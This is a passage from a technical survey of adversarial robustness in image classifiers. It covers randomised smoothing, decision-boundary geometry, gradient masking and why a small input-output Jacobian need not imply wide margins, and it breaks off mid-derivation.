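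The clearest exception is the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which is more robust to small L-infinity perturbations than an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues found that it was less accurate under Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$, at 78.2% against 96.9% for the ordinary network. This is probably because it learned to threshold its input, which removes small changes to every pixel but not the large changes that Gaussian noise makes to some pixels.

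### Small error sets close to most inputs

A different argument for the link makes no assumption about the boundary. It rests on isoperimetric inequalities, which limit how far a set of a given size can stay from everything else. Take any set of errors that contains a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image, with $\mu$ below one half. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most

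$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

and a half-space reaches this limit. Any other shape puts the errors closer to the typical noisy copy.

This is the same expression as in the linear case, but it applies to the noisy images. The clean image can be much farther from the boundary. Suppose its decision region is a ball of radius 14.8 centred on it. At $\sigma = 0.5$, about 1% of noisy copies fall outside the ball, so the flat formula would give a margin of 1.2 instead of 14.8. The noisy copies typically lie within 0.8 of the edge, as the inequality requires.

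To draw conclusions about clean inputs, one has to apply an isoperimetric inequality to the data distribution instead. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz et al., 2018) does this for an artificial task whose data distribution is known exactly. Each input lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1.0 and 1.3, and the classifier has to predict which one.

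A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million test points. PGD was restricted to moving along the sphere so that the correct label could not change, and it still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The explanation is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. The error set that stays furthest from the other points, for its size, is a cap around one pole. In 500 dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface must reach to within about 0.10 of the equator, where most points are. Gilmer and colleagues prove that for any classifier with an error rate of $\mu$ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

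$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

The trained networks came close to this limit despite having very different architectures. The limit rises very slowly as the classifier improves. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in ten million raises it only from 0.10 to 0.23.

The theorem does not apply when the error rate is exactly zero, which one of their networks achieved. Its boundary was an ellipsoid, so they could check every direction from its coefficients. All 500 coefficients were correct when the network was trained on unlimited data. Most were wrong when it was trained on a million examples, yet it still made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, because coefficients that were too large in some directions offset those that were too small in others at nearly every random point.

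*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) applies the same reasoning to whole classes instead of error sets. If a class takes up a large enough share of a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point on the sphere is close to that class.

It is doubtful how far this carries over to real images. The spheres are equally wide in every direction, while digit images vary a lot in a few directions and little in most. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial error set for MNIST that contains 1% of the data and lies at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. So the network's error rate on clean digits doesn't require its margins to be this small, and a defence could enlarge them without first reducing test error.

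### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns noise into a proof of robustness by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier takes an image, adds normal noise many times, runs the original network (the base classifier) on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove how far an attacker must move the image to change the result. If the most common label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, no L2 perturbation shorter than

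$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can do it.

With two classes, the proof finds the base classifier that would lose votes fastest. Suppose 97.7% of the noisy copies get label A at $\sigma = 0.5$, and an attacker moves the image by a vector of length $a$. Among all base classifiers with that vote share, the worst has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's move. Its vote share for A falls to $\Phi(2 - a/0.5)$, which stays above one half until $a$ reaches 1.0. Every other base classifier keeps at least as many votes, so the guaranteed radius is 1.0. The vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because the base classifier might be the worst one.

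For a linear base classifier with two classes, smoothing changes nothing and the guaranteed radius equals the margin. For a neural network, the guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. Suppose the cone whose tip is 0.01 from the image is added to a half-space with a margin of 1.0. Almost none of the noisy copies fall in the cone, so the vote remains at 97.7% and the smoothed classifier keeps its radius of 1.0. However, the original network still changes its label when the image moves 0.01 to the tip of the cone.

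The vote shares are estimated by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 noisy copies certifies a radius of at most about $3.8\sigma$ at 99.9% confidence. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Cohen and colleagues also had to train the base classifier on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean ones may not recognise them. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of ImageNet test images correctly, and 49% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With $\sigma = 1.0$, it labelled 12% correctly with a certified radius of at least 3.0, but clean accuracy dropped to 44%. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) still described randomised smoothing as the state of the art for certified L2 robustness.

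### When a noise test supports a conclusion about attacks

If noise changes the label, the norm of that noise is an upper bound on the margin. This bound is weak, about 14 for the digits at $\sigma = 0.5$.

A lower bound is what a defender wants, and for the original network it takes an assumption about shape. Convexity is enough. If the decision region is convex, it lies entirely on one side of a flat surface that touches it at the boundary point nearest to the image. Its label-keeping share $\rho$ then can't exceed that of a half-space with the same margin, so

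$$\Delta \geq \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\rho).$$

A share of 97.7% at $\sigma = 0.5$ would guarantee a margin of at least 1.0. If instead the set of inputs with other labels is convex, as with the cone, the inequality is reversed and the same share shows only that the margin is at most 1.0. A single flat boundary satisfies both conditions, so noise determines its margin exactly. Unlike the regions of a linear classifier, those of a neural network need not be convex. Without some such assumption, an adversarial example can be arbitrarily close to the image even when the share is indistinguishable from 100%.

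The conclusion holds for the smoothed classifier without any assumption about shape, but it requires the vote shares for each image. A noise test that reports only average accuracy over a test set does not provide them.

Testing with noise can also help detect gradient masking. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had seemed to work only because of gradient masking, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. A defence that withstands gradient attacks but does no better under noise is therefore suspect, although the MNIST network shows that real robustness in one norm can come with worse performance under noise.

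If the Jacobian penalty improves accuracy under random noise, that is evidence that a larger share of the points near an input keep its label. It is evidence of larger margins only if the penalty has not also changed the curvature of the boundaries, and a noise test can't separate these two effects.

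## Whether larger regions go with greater robustness in trained networks

One way to avoid this ambiguity is to measure the margin and the curvature of the boundary separately. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. It uses 100 test images, ten from each class, that the networks classify correctly.

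### Distances in many directions

For each image, Paiton and colleagues search for the shortest L2 perturbation that changes the label. They then repeatedly search for the shortest one at right angles to all those already found, until they have 50. Every perturbed image has to stay within the valid pixel range. The length of the first perturbation is an estimate of the margin. The later lengths show how far the region extends in other directions, although 50 directions are a small part of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

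The table compares two ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training at a perturbation size of 0.5. Each entry is the number of images, out of 100, whose boundary is further away than the given distance. Paiton and colleagues report accuracies, and dividing these by each network's clean accuracy gives the counts.

| L2 distance | Ordinary, first direction | Ordinary, tenth direction | Adversarial, first direction | Adversarial, tenth direction |
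|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

Interpolating between the rows gives a median margin of about 0.11 after ordinary training and about 0.84 after adversarial training. (The paper's abstract says that distances "reduce" after adversarial training, but its results and main text show an increase.) The adversarially trained network is less accurate on clean images, at 90.8% compared with 95.3% for the ordinarily trained one.

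These margins aren't independent evidence that a wide margin makes a network robust, because the two first-direction columns are already a robustness test. As with any attack, the distances are also only upper bounds.

The median distance to the boundary in the tenth direction rose from about 0.17 to about 1.5. Some increase was inevitable, because the tenth distance can't be shorter than the first, but it grew by about the same factor as the first, roughly eight. So adversarial training pushed the boundary back in all ten directions, rather than just removing a few nearby spikes of other classes. It is still unknown whether the volume of the local region also grew, because more than 3,000 dimensions remain unmeasured.

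Paiton and colleagues also drew 100 random directions within each subspace to see what happens between the axes. The distance to the boundary usually changed smoothly and grew slowly as they added dimensions. They take this as evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or come from sharp protrusions of the boundary. However, they report distances only for directions in which the boundary lies within the valid pixel range, which are the directions in which an attacker could succeed. These make up at least 40% of the directions for the ordinary network and at least 60% for the adversarially trained one.

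On MNIST, with 500 test images, the distances to the boundary were much longer. They exceeded 2.0 for about 2% of the images after ordinary training and for 70% after adversarial training. The boundary also lay outside the valid pixel range more often. In the six-dimensional subspaces of the ordinarily trained network, 90% of random directions met it only there.

### Curvature and architecture

The search found 50 perpendicular directions for every image, so either the boundaries bend round the image in many directions or the attack missed the nearest points by a long way. If an image had one flat boundary nearby and the attack found the nearest point on it, every direction perpendicular to that perturbation would run parallel to the boundary and never cross it. A CIFAR-10 image has nine rival classes, so flat boundaries could account for at most nine of the 50 directions.

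Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature at boundary points for 50 of the images. They used smooth activation functions because ReLU networks don't have the second derivatives that the calculation needs. Every boundary point had both positive curvature, where the boundary bends towards the image, and negative curvature, where it bends away. The curvature was notably larger in the subspaces that the attack had found than in random ones. This would explain why Fawzi and colleagues' formula for random subspaces fits trained networks so well even though their boundaries are not flat, because a random subspace mostly misses the directions in which they curve.

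Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter. In ordinarily trained networks, the average curvature tended to be more negative, meaning the boundary bent away from the image more than towards it. Noise crosses such a boundary less often than a flat one at the same distance. A noise test would therefore tend to understate how much adversarial training widens the margin.

To test whether architecture matters, Paiton and colleagues repeated the measurements on a much larger network, WideResNet-70-16. The two ordinarily trained networks had nearly the same boundary distances. Between the two adversarially trained networks, the larger one had longer distances, but this difference was much smaller than the one between ordinary and adversarial training. They conclude that the training method affects distance and curvature much more than architecture or test accuracy does. This is encouraging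 for defences that try to move the boundary with a training penalty. But the comparison covers only two designs, both residual networks, with one training run for each CIFAR-10 model, and the curvature results for the larger design come from ten images.

Paiton and colleagues compare finished networks, whereas Mickisch and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, tracked the distance from the data to the boundary during training on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Under ordinary training, the boundary kept moving closer to the images even after error rates were already low. Adversarial training appeared to prevent this. A fair test of a defence should therefore control for the length of training, because stopping early might also leave the boundary farther from the images.

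### Regions that training images share

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relationship Between Adversarial Robustness and Decision Region*, count regions instead of measuring distances. Their "decision regions" are activation regions defined only by the network's last hidden layer. Two inputs share a region if the same units in that layer are positive. Units in earlier layers may still switch on or off within such a region, so the network need not be linear there. One class's decision region can contain a great many of these activation regions.

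Park and colleagues call a region populated if it contains at least one training image. Their measure is the number of populated regions divided by the number of training images. This ratio is near one when almost every training image has a region to itself, and it falls as more images share regions.

The main example is a pair of networks with six convolution blocks, trained on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 2,048 for Network A and 128 for Network B. The two had similar accuracy, but their ratios of populated regions to training images were 0.99 and 0.007. With 50,000 training images, that is about 49,500 populated regions in Network A and 350 in Network B. Network B was more robust under FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, and the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in small steps.

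They then looked for the same pattern in 947 models, using three architectures on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with L-infinity PGD limits of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.0313 respectively. In most combinations of architecture and dataset, models with a higher ratio had lower robust accuracy. The 947 models are snapshots, taken at different epochs, of 180 training runs that combined the three architectures and three datasets with four batch sizes and five random seeds. Snapshots of the same run are not independent, so a regression that treats them as separate observations overstates its statistical significance. Batch size and training time also vary between the models, and either could affect both the ratio and the robustness.

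Even when the ratio is low, an attacker may need to change an image only slightly to move it out of its region. A region that contains thousands of training images must extend from one to another, but its edge can still be very close to each of them, as in the thin slab discussed earlier.

The ratio can also change while the classifier stays the same, since extra units can split activation regions without affecting the logits. A correlation between the ratio and robustness must therefore depend on how training affects both.

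Park and colleagues suggest that Network B withstands attacks because its final layer's weight vectors for the ten classes point in similar directions. In the examples they show, an attack moves the logits almost in parallel, so the correct class stays ahead. Across the models, a lower ratio went with more similar weight vectors in eight of the nine combinations of architecture and dataset. The exception, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, showed no significant relationship.

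But similar weight vectors do not by themselves protect a network. Adding the same large vector to all ten can make them as close to parallel as we like while shifting every logit by the same amount, which does not change the logit gaps or the labels. The correct class stays ahead because the attack changes the logit gaps only slightly, and that needs a separate explanation.

### Attacks that fail because the gradient is zero

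One possible explanation is gradient masking. PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one. But if the gradient is exactly zero, PGD doesn't change the image, and the attack fails no matter how close the boundary is.

Very confident predictions can make the gradient of the usual training loss vanish. If the correct class leads its nearest rival by a logit gap of $g$, the gradient with respect to the logits shrinks roughly in proportion to $e^{-g}$. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero once $g$ is a little over 100. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant has the same effect without moving any decision boundary.

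Park and colleagues were aware of the problem and sorted the failed PGD attacks on Networks A and B into those with a zero gradient and those with a non-zero one. Their account of parallel logits concerns the non-zero group, but robust accuracy under PGD counts both groups as successes for the defence. Showing that a low ratio goes with wide margins would require attacking the zero-gradient images again with a method that doesn't need the gradient of this loss.

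RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, accepts only defences whose gradients with respect to the input are generally non-zero. According to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, defences that break this or another of its entry rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without substantially improving robustness.

The same doubt applies to a defence that Park and colleagues built on their finding. They add a training term that pulls each image's last-layer features towards the average of its class's most populated region, and another that rewards being inside that region. The next table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD.

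| Network and training | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Populated-region ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-block network, ordinary | 38.8% | 77.9% | 0.101 |
| Six-block network, adversarial | 53.8% | 70.7% | 0.099 |
| Six-block network, both region terms | 54.5% | 80.4% | 0.017 |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 33.5% | 77.0% | 0.065 |
| ResNet-18, averaging term only | 49.3% | 76.5% | 0.061 |

On the six-block network, adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 15 percentage points and left the ratio almost unchanged. The region terms reached about the same robust accuracy with a ratio about one-sixth as large. On ResNet-18, the averaging term alone added almost 16 points and barely changed the ratio. The gains in robust accuracy in these cases therefore did not come mainly from a reduction in the number of populated regions. Adversarial training did lower the ratio on the other two architectures,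 from 0.115 to 0.069 on VGG-16 and from 0.065 to 0.046 on ResNet-18, and Park and colleagues cite this as support for the relationship between the ratio and robustness.

The robust accuracy of the undefended networks is also suspiciously high. The L-infinity limit of 0.0313 allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 1.7, and the ordinary ResNet-50 of Paiton and colleagues had a decision boundary within an L2 distance of 0.5 of all 100 images. The comparison is rough because the norms and the networks differ. Still, when an undefended network keeps more than a third of its labels under PGD, there is good reason to suspect that the attack is too weak.

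AutoAttack would be a better test because it doesn't rely on one loss or one kind of search. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks (2020)* combines two new versions of PGD with two other attacks, FAB and Square Attack. Square Attack searches at random and needs no gradients. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers that had proposed robust models, this ensemble gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases. Park and colleagues give their AutoAttack figures only in an appendix. In the main text, the regressions, the comparison of Networks A and B and the test of the new defence all use FGSM and its iterated variants.

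Park and colleagues' comparisons within a single network avoid some of these problems, because the batch size and length of training are the same for every image. They took 1,000 correctly classified test images that fell into regions populated by training images and 1,000 that fell outside them. The first group was more robust under every attack. In a VGG-16, training images in the most populated region of their class were also more robust than the rest, and the network gave their correct class higher logits. This could mean that images typical of their class lie further from the boundary, or equally that the zero-gradient problem is worst for the most confident predictions. In a revised version of the work, *On the Relationship between Populated Regions and Adversarial Robustness*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) still claim a strong relationship, though the title no longer refers to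 decision regions.

### The thickness of a boundary

Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary Thickness and Robustness in Learning Models*, measure the thickness of the boundary between decision regions rather than the size of the regions. Along a straight line from an image to an adversarial example of another class, the network's confidence shifts from the original label to the new one. The boundary thickness is the length of the part of the line where that confidence lies between two chosen levels. They found that thicker boundaries went with greater robustness, both to attacks and to other changes in the images, and that several common training techniques thicken the boundary.

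Boundary thickness depends on the scale of the logits. Halving all the logits of a linear classifier doubles its thickness, because the probabilities change half as fast along the line. The boundary and every margin stay the same. Halving the logits also halves every entry of the input-output Jacobian. A method that shrinks the Jacobian could therefore thicken the boundary without moving it away from any image, so an increase in thickness alone would not show that the regions had grown.

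The association Yang and colleagues found is still informative, because training does not usually just rescale the logits. If a network's logits change more slowly but the gaps between them at the data stay the same, both the thickness and the margin should increase. Readers can distinguish this from rescaling only if a study reports the logit gaps along with the thickness.

Burfitt and colleagues (2026) study the volume of the decision boundary, but they relate it to accuracy on clean data, not to robustness. Clean accuracy can't stand in for robustness here, because in the comparison by Paiton and colleagues, the network with higher clean accuracy had margins about one-eighth as wide as the other network's.

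### Adversarial examples with large regions

A defence can also use the volume around an input directly. Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, draw random points from a small hypercube around the input and return the label that most of them receive. The method resembles randomised smoothing but lacks its guarantee. It works if an adversarial example lies just across the boundary from the correct region, so that most of the volume around it still has the right label. Attacks that minimise the size of the perturbation produce such examples.

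An attacker who knows about the vote can construct adversarial examples that keep their wrong label under small random changes, as He, Li and Song (2018) did in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*. These examples evaded a defence that considers only a small neighbourhood of the input. Adversarial examples can therefore lie in sizeable regions, and an input's label can be wrong even when most small random changes leave it the same.

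He and colleagues also compared the boundaries around normal and adversarial images by measuring the distance to them in many random directions. Paiton and colleagues criticise the choice of directions. On MNIST, He and colleagues generated 784 perpendicular directions and then clipped the perturbed images to the valid pixel range, which changes the angles between the directions. When Paiton and colleagues repeated this for 100 images, no pair remained perpendicular. The measured distances may therefore cover the space unevenly. This doesn't affect the finding that adversarial examples can withstand small random changes, which doesn't depend on the directions being perpendicular.

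When a picture shows large regions around a test image, the class of each region matters as well as its size. A wide region protects an image that starts inside it with the correct label. But a wide region of the wrong class next to it makes an attack easier, because the attacker does not need to aim precisely.

### Volume at a fixed margin

Among the quantities these studies measure, only the distance to the nearest boundary is related to robustness by definition. Boundary thickness and a low populated-region ratio have correlated with robustness in experiments, but both can change without any decision boundary moving. None of the studies compares networks with similar margins but different volumes, or the reverse.

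Two networks that classify the same test images correctly, with the same margin for each image, would have the same robust accuracy under a perfect attack, even if their local regions differed greatly in volume. Volume can therefore help predict robustness only to the extent that it correlates with the margin in real networks. Measuring that correlation would require many independently trained networks, with the label-keeping share and the distance at which a strong attack succeeds recorded for the same images in each.

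In tests by Ford and colleagues, an adversarially trained MNIST network did better under attack but worse under Gaussian noise. This is the closest example to volume and margin giving different results. But the noise changes many pixels by far more than the attack is allowed to, so the example also reflects the difference between the two kinds of perturbation.

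## The argument from a small Jacobian to a distant boundary

Only the margin is tied to robustness by definition, so the Jacobian penalty has to widen margins if it is to work in the way its proponents describe. Hoffman and colleagues argue for this briefly. Large Jacobian entries make the logits sensitive to perturbations, so with smaller entries the predictions vary less "and hence decision cells enlarge on average". Jakubovitz and Giryes give a fuller version, which has four steps:

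1. Close to an image, the logits change linearly, at rates given by the Jacobian.
2. The distance to the boundary with a rival class is then roughly the logit gap divided by the length of the difference between the two logits' gradients. The margin is roughly the smallest of these distances.
3. This estimate is at least the smallest logit gap divided by $\sqrt{2}$ times the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian.
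4. The classification loss keeps the logit gaps large while the penalty shrinks the Frobenius norm, so the margin grows.

Step 3 is a theorem. The other three hold only under conditions that the penalty does not enforce.

### The first-order margin and its lower bound

The estimate in step 2 is the first-order margin, the smallest of the distances that DeepFool computes before its first step. For an image $x$ with predicted label $y$ it is

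$$\Delta_1(x) = \min_{k \neq y} \frac{z_y(x) - z_k(x)}{\|\nabla z_y(x) - \nabla z_k(x)\|_2}.$$

If the logits are linear, $\Delta_1$ is exactly the margin.

The lower bound in step 3 is

$$\Delta_1(x) \geq \frac{\min_{k \neq y}\left(z_y(x) - z_k(x)\right)}{\sqrt{2}\,\|J(x)\|_F}.$$

To prove it, take any two vectors $a$ and $b$. Since $\|a-b\|^2 + \|a+b\|^2 = 2\|a\|^2 + 2\|b\|^2$, the squared length of $a - b$ is at most $2(\|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2)$. Now let $a$ and $b$ be the Jacobian's rows for $y$ and $k$. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared lengths of all the rows, so

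$$\|\nabla z_y - \nabla z_k\|_2^2 \leq 2\left(\|\nabla z_y\|_2^2 + \|\nabla z_k\|_2^2\right) \leq 2\|J\|_F^2.$$

Taking square roots gives a limit on every denominator in $\Delta_1$, and no numerator is below the smallest gap. This proves the bound.

The bound from the Jacobian's Frobenius norm applies only to the first-order approximation of the margin. It is often loose, because the norm counts all ten rows of a digit classifier's Jacobian, while the boundary between two classes depends only on the difference between two of those rows.

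### The same margin with a tenfold difference in norm

Consider two linear classifiers, each with two inputs and two classes. Both have a logit gap of 4 at the same image. The table gives the rows of their Jacobians.

| Rows of the Jacobian | Frobenius norm | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| (10, 1) and (10, −1) | 14.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

In both cases the difference between the rows is (0, 2), which has length 2, so the margin is 4/2 = 2.0. The 10s change both logits equally, so they cancel in the difference.

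Training that turned the lower classifier into the upper one would cut the norm by a factor of ten and raise the lower bound by the same factor, without changing any input's label. The classification loss would not penalise this change, because the softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits. In a neural network, subtracting the average of the ten final-layer weight vectors from each of them, and doing the same with the biases, removes the shared part of the Jacobian without changing any probability.

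The size of this shared part in trained networks has to be measured. The final-layer weight vectors of Park and colleagues' Network B pointed in similar directions, which suggests that the shared part can be substantial.

### Dividing all the logits by ten

Rescaling the logits can thicken a boundary without moving it, which also undermines step 4. Dividing every logit by ten divides both the Jacobian and the logit gaps by ten, so the first-order margin and its lower bound stay the same. A smaller Jacobian norm is therefore evidence of a wider margin only if the logit gaps have not shrunk in proportion.

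Jakubovitz and Giryes rely on the classification loss to keep the gaps large. For two classes and a gap of $g$, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-g})$, which falls as the gap grows but is already close to zero at moderate gaps. A large gap can therefore shrink to a moderate one with almost no increase in the loss.

The next table shows this for the upper classifier above, with all its logits multiplied by different constants. The penalty is half the squared Frobenius norm times 0.01, the coefficient that Hoffman and colleagues use for the digits.

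| Logit gap | Frobenius norm | Margin | Loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.1 | 2.0 | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 5.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| 0.4 | 0.14 | 2.0 | 0.513 | 0.000 | 0.513 |

The total of loss and penalty is lowest at a gap of about 5.1. A network that starts with a gap of 20 can cut its Jacobian to about a quarter by rescaling alone, and training will favour this. Rescaling down to a gap of 0.4 would raise the loss by far more than it would lower the penalty.

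Once further rescaling stops lowering the training objective, a wider margin can still lower it. For a linear classifier with two classes and no shared part, the Frobenius norm is $g/(\sqrt{2}\Delta)$, where $g$ is the logit gap and $\Delta$ is the margin. Doubling the margin to 4.0 at a gap of 5.1 would cut the penalty from 0.016 to 0.004 and leave the loss unchanged. So the penalty does push towards wider margins. This fits Hoffman and colleagues' observation that for linear models it reduces to ordinary L2 regularisation of the weights, which is known to widen margins. They measured a roughly thirtyfold fall in the norm on the digits, but without the logit gaps we can't tell how much of that fall came from wider margins.

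The limit also depends on the softmax staying fixed. Hoffman and colleagues define the softmax with a temperature, which divides the logits before the exponential and is usually 1. If training could lower the temperature to 0.1, dividing the logits by ten would leave the predicted probabilities, and so the classification loss, unchanged.

Jakubovitz and Giryes found a real case of this when they penalised the Jacobian of an earlier layer's outputs instead of the logits. The layers after it carry no penalty, so they can multiply the shrunken values back up. On MNIST, the average DeepFool perturbation was 34.2% of the image's length with the penalty on the logits, 28.2% with it one layer earlier, 23.2% with it two layers earlier, and 20.7% with no defence. Jakubovitz and Giryes attribute the decline at earlier layers partly to compensation by the later ones.

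The results with frozen later layers support that explanation. Compared with an undefended network of the same design, a penalty two layers before the logits lengthened the perturbations by 28% when the later layers were frozen and by 12% when they were free to adapt. A penalty one layer before the logits lengthened them by 47% and 36%, respectively. However, freezing makes good accuracy harder to reach.

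In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) tested how the loss and the penalty balance by training a fully connected network on 1,000 MNIST images. They combined adversarial training, weight decay and a Jacobian penalty of varying strength. With a weak penalty, the Jacobian's norm rose during training. Only a strong penalty brought it to zero, and performance then deteriorated severely. This would be expected if lowering the loss requires logit gaps and weight decay stops the network from producing them with constant offsets alone.

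### Slopes at the image and slopes further out

The first-order margin and the penalty both use the Jacobian at the image, but the boundary is some distance away. Suppose the logit gap to the nearest rival stays at 4 as an image moves up to 0.1 in some direction, then falls by 400 per unit of distance, reaching zero at 0.11. If the logits are also flat in every other direction near the image, the Jacobian there is zero. The penalty is then zero and the first-order margin is infinite, although the real margin is at most 0.11.

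The estimate can also understate the distance to the boundary. If the gap falls steeply at first and then levels off above zero, the first-order margin is short even when no boundary is nearby.

Jakubovitz and Giryes' informal argument for the penalty has the same weakness. By the mean value theorem, if an attack moves an image from $x$ to $x'$, then

$$\frac{\|z(x') - z(x)\|_2}{\|x' - x\|_2} \leq \|J(x'')\|_F$$

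for some point $x''$ on the line between them. An attack that changes the logits a lot over a short distance therefore needs a large Jacobian somewhere along the way, but not at $x$, where the penalty applies. In their digit network the norm was about 1.7 times as large at DeepFool's perturbed images as at the originals, even after training with the penalty. They also tried penalising the Jacobian at perturbed images and at the points where its norm is largest, which the inequality would seem to favour, but penalising it at the original images worked best.

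Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion. It contains the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, here of the logit gap. Over a distance $r$, the gap can then fall by up to

$$\|g\|_2\, r + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda r^2,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the gap and $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian in absolute value. (Yu and colleagues use a coarser sum over all coordinates and eigenvalues.) With a gap of 4, a gradient of length 1 and no curvature, the boundary is at a distance of 4.0. With $\lambda = 6$ it may be as close as 1.0. Halving the gradient would then raise this distance only to 1.07, and removing the gradient altogether only to 1.15. When the Hessian term dominates, a smaller Jacobian at the image hardly matters. Yu and colleagues include both terms in their indicator of robustness, but their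 training method controls only the Jacobian.

A guarantee needs a limit on the slopes everywhere between the image and the attacker's reach. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, prove one. Choose a radius $R$, and let $K_k(R)$ be the greatest length of $\nabla z_y - \nabla z_k$ anywhere in the ball of radius $R$ around the image. Then no perturbation shorter than

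$$\min\left(R,\; \min_{k \neq y} \frac{z_y(x) - z_k(x)}{K_k(R)}\right)$$

can change the label. The proof follows the straight line from the image to the perturbed image. Along it, the gap to class $k$ falls by at most $K_k(R)$ per unit of distance, so closing the gap takes a length of at least the gap divided by $K_k(R)$. This holds only while the line stays inside the ball, so the guarantee can't exceed $R$.

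One can choose the radius $R$ that gives the largest guarantee. In the example with the sudden drop, a radius of 0.1 gives a guarantee of 0.1, close to the true distance of 0.11. A larger radius includes the region where the slope is 400, and gives a guarantee of only 4/400 = 0.01. The theorem assumes continuous derivatives, but rounding off the corner barely changes these figures. For linear classifiers, the guarantee equals the margin.

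A limit on the slopes that holds over the whole input space would also give 0.01 here. Hein and Andriushchenko object to such global limits because an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant within each class and changes steeply between classes, and a global limit reflects only the steep parts. In their experiments, the local limits were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

Local bounds on the Jacobian are hard to compute for deep networks. With one hidden layer, moving the image by up to $R$ changes a hidden unit's input by at most $R$ times the length of its weight vector, which bounds the unit's derivative over the whole ball of radius $R$ around the image. Hein and Andriushchenko combine these bounds across units, but the computation required grows rapidly with depth.

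Global limits are much cheaper. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) derives

$$\|\nabla z_y - \nabla z_k\|_2 \leq \sqrt{2}\,\prod_{\ell}\|W_\ell\|_2$$

for every input, where $\|W_\ell\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the weights of layer $\ell$ can lengthen a vector. The $\sqrt{2}$ has the same origin as in Jakubovitz and Giryes' bound, since it is the length of a vector with one entry of 1 and one of −1. The product is usually far too large, because it assumes that the worst directions of all the layers line up.

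If $L$ is any such limit on how fast the whole logit vector can change, a logit gap above $\sqrt{2}Lc$ guarantees that no perturbation of length $c$ changes the label. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes a training method by Tsuzuku and colleagues that builds this condition into the loss by adjusting the logit gaps.

One can test whether the Jacobian penalty also lowers slopes over a region. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes proven upper limits on the rate of change of a network's output within a given radius, for an ordinary network and for one trained with Hoffman and colleagues' penalty. It reports that these limits align with the success rates of attacks of the same radius, and it also derives certified radii for the penalised MNIST network. The limits on the rate of change suit the argument better than the Jacobian's norm at the images, because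 they cover the space in which the attacker searches. Each certificate still comes from a calculation on the finished network, not from training with the penalty.

### Perturbations measured in other norms

So far both the perturbation and the gradient have been measured by their L2 length. For an L-infinity attack, the gradient needs a different norm. Let $g$ be the gradient of the logit gap, and let the attacker change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$. As in FGSM, the best step for a linear function changes every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, here with the sign opposite to $g_i$. To first order, this reduces the gap by

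$$\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1.$$

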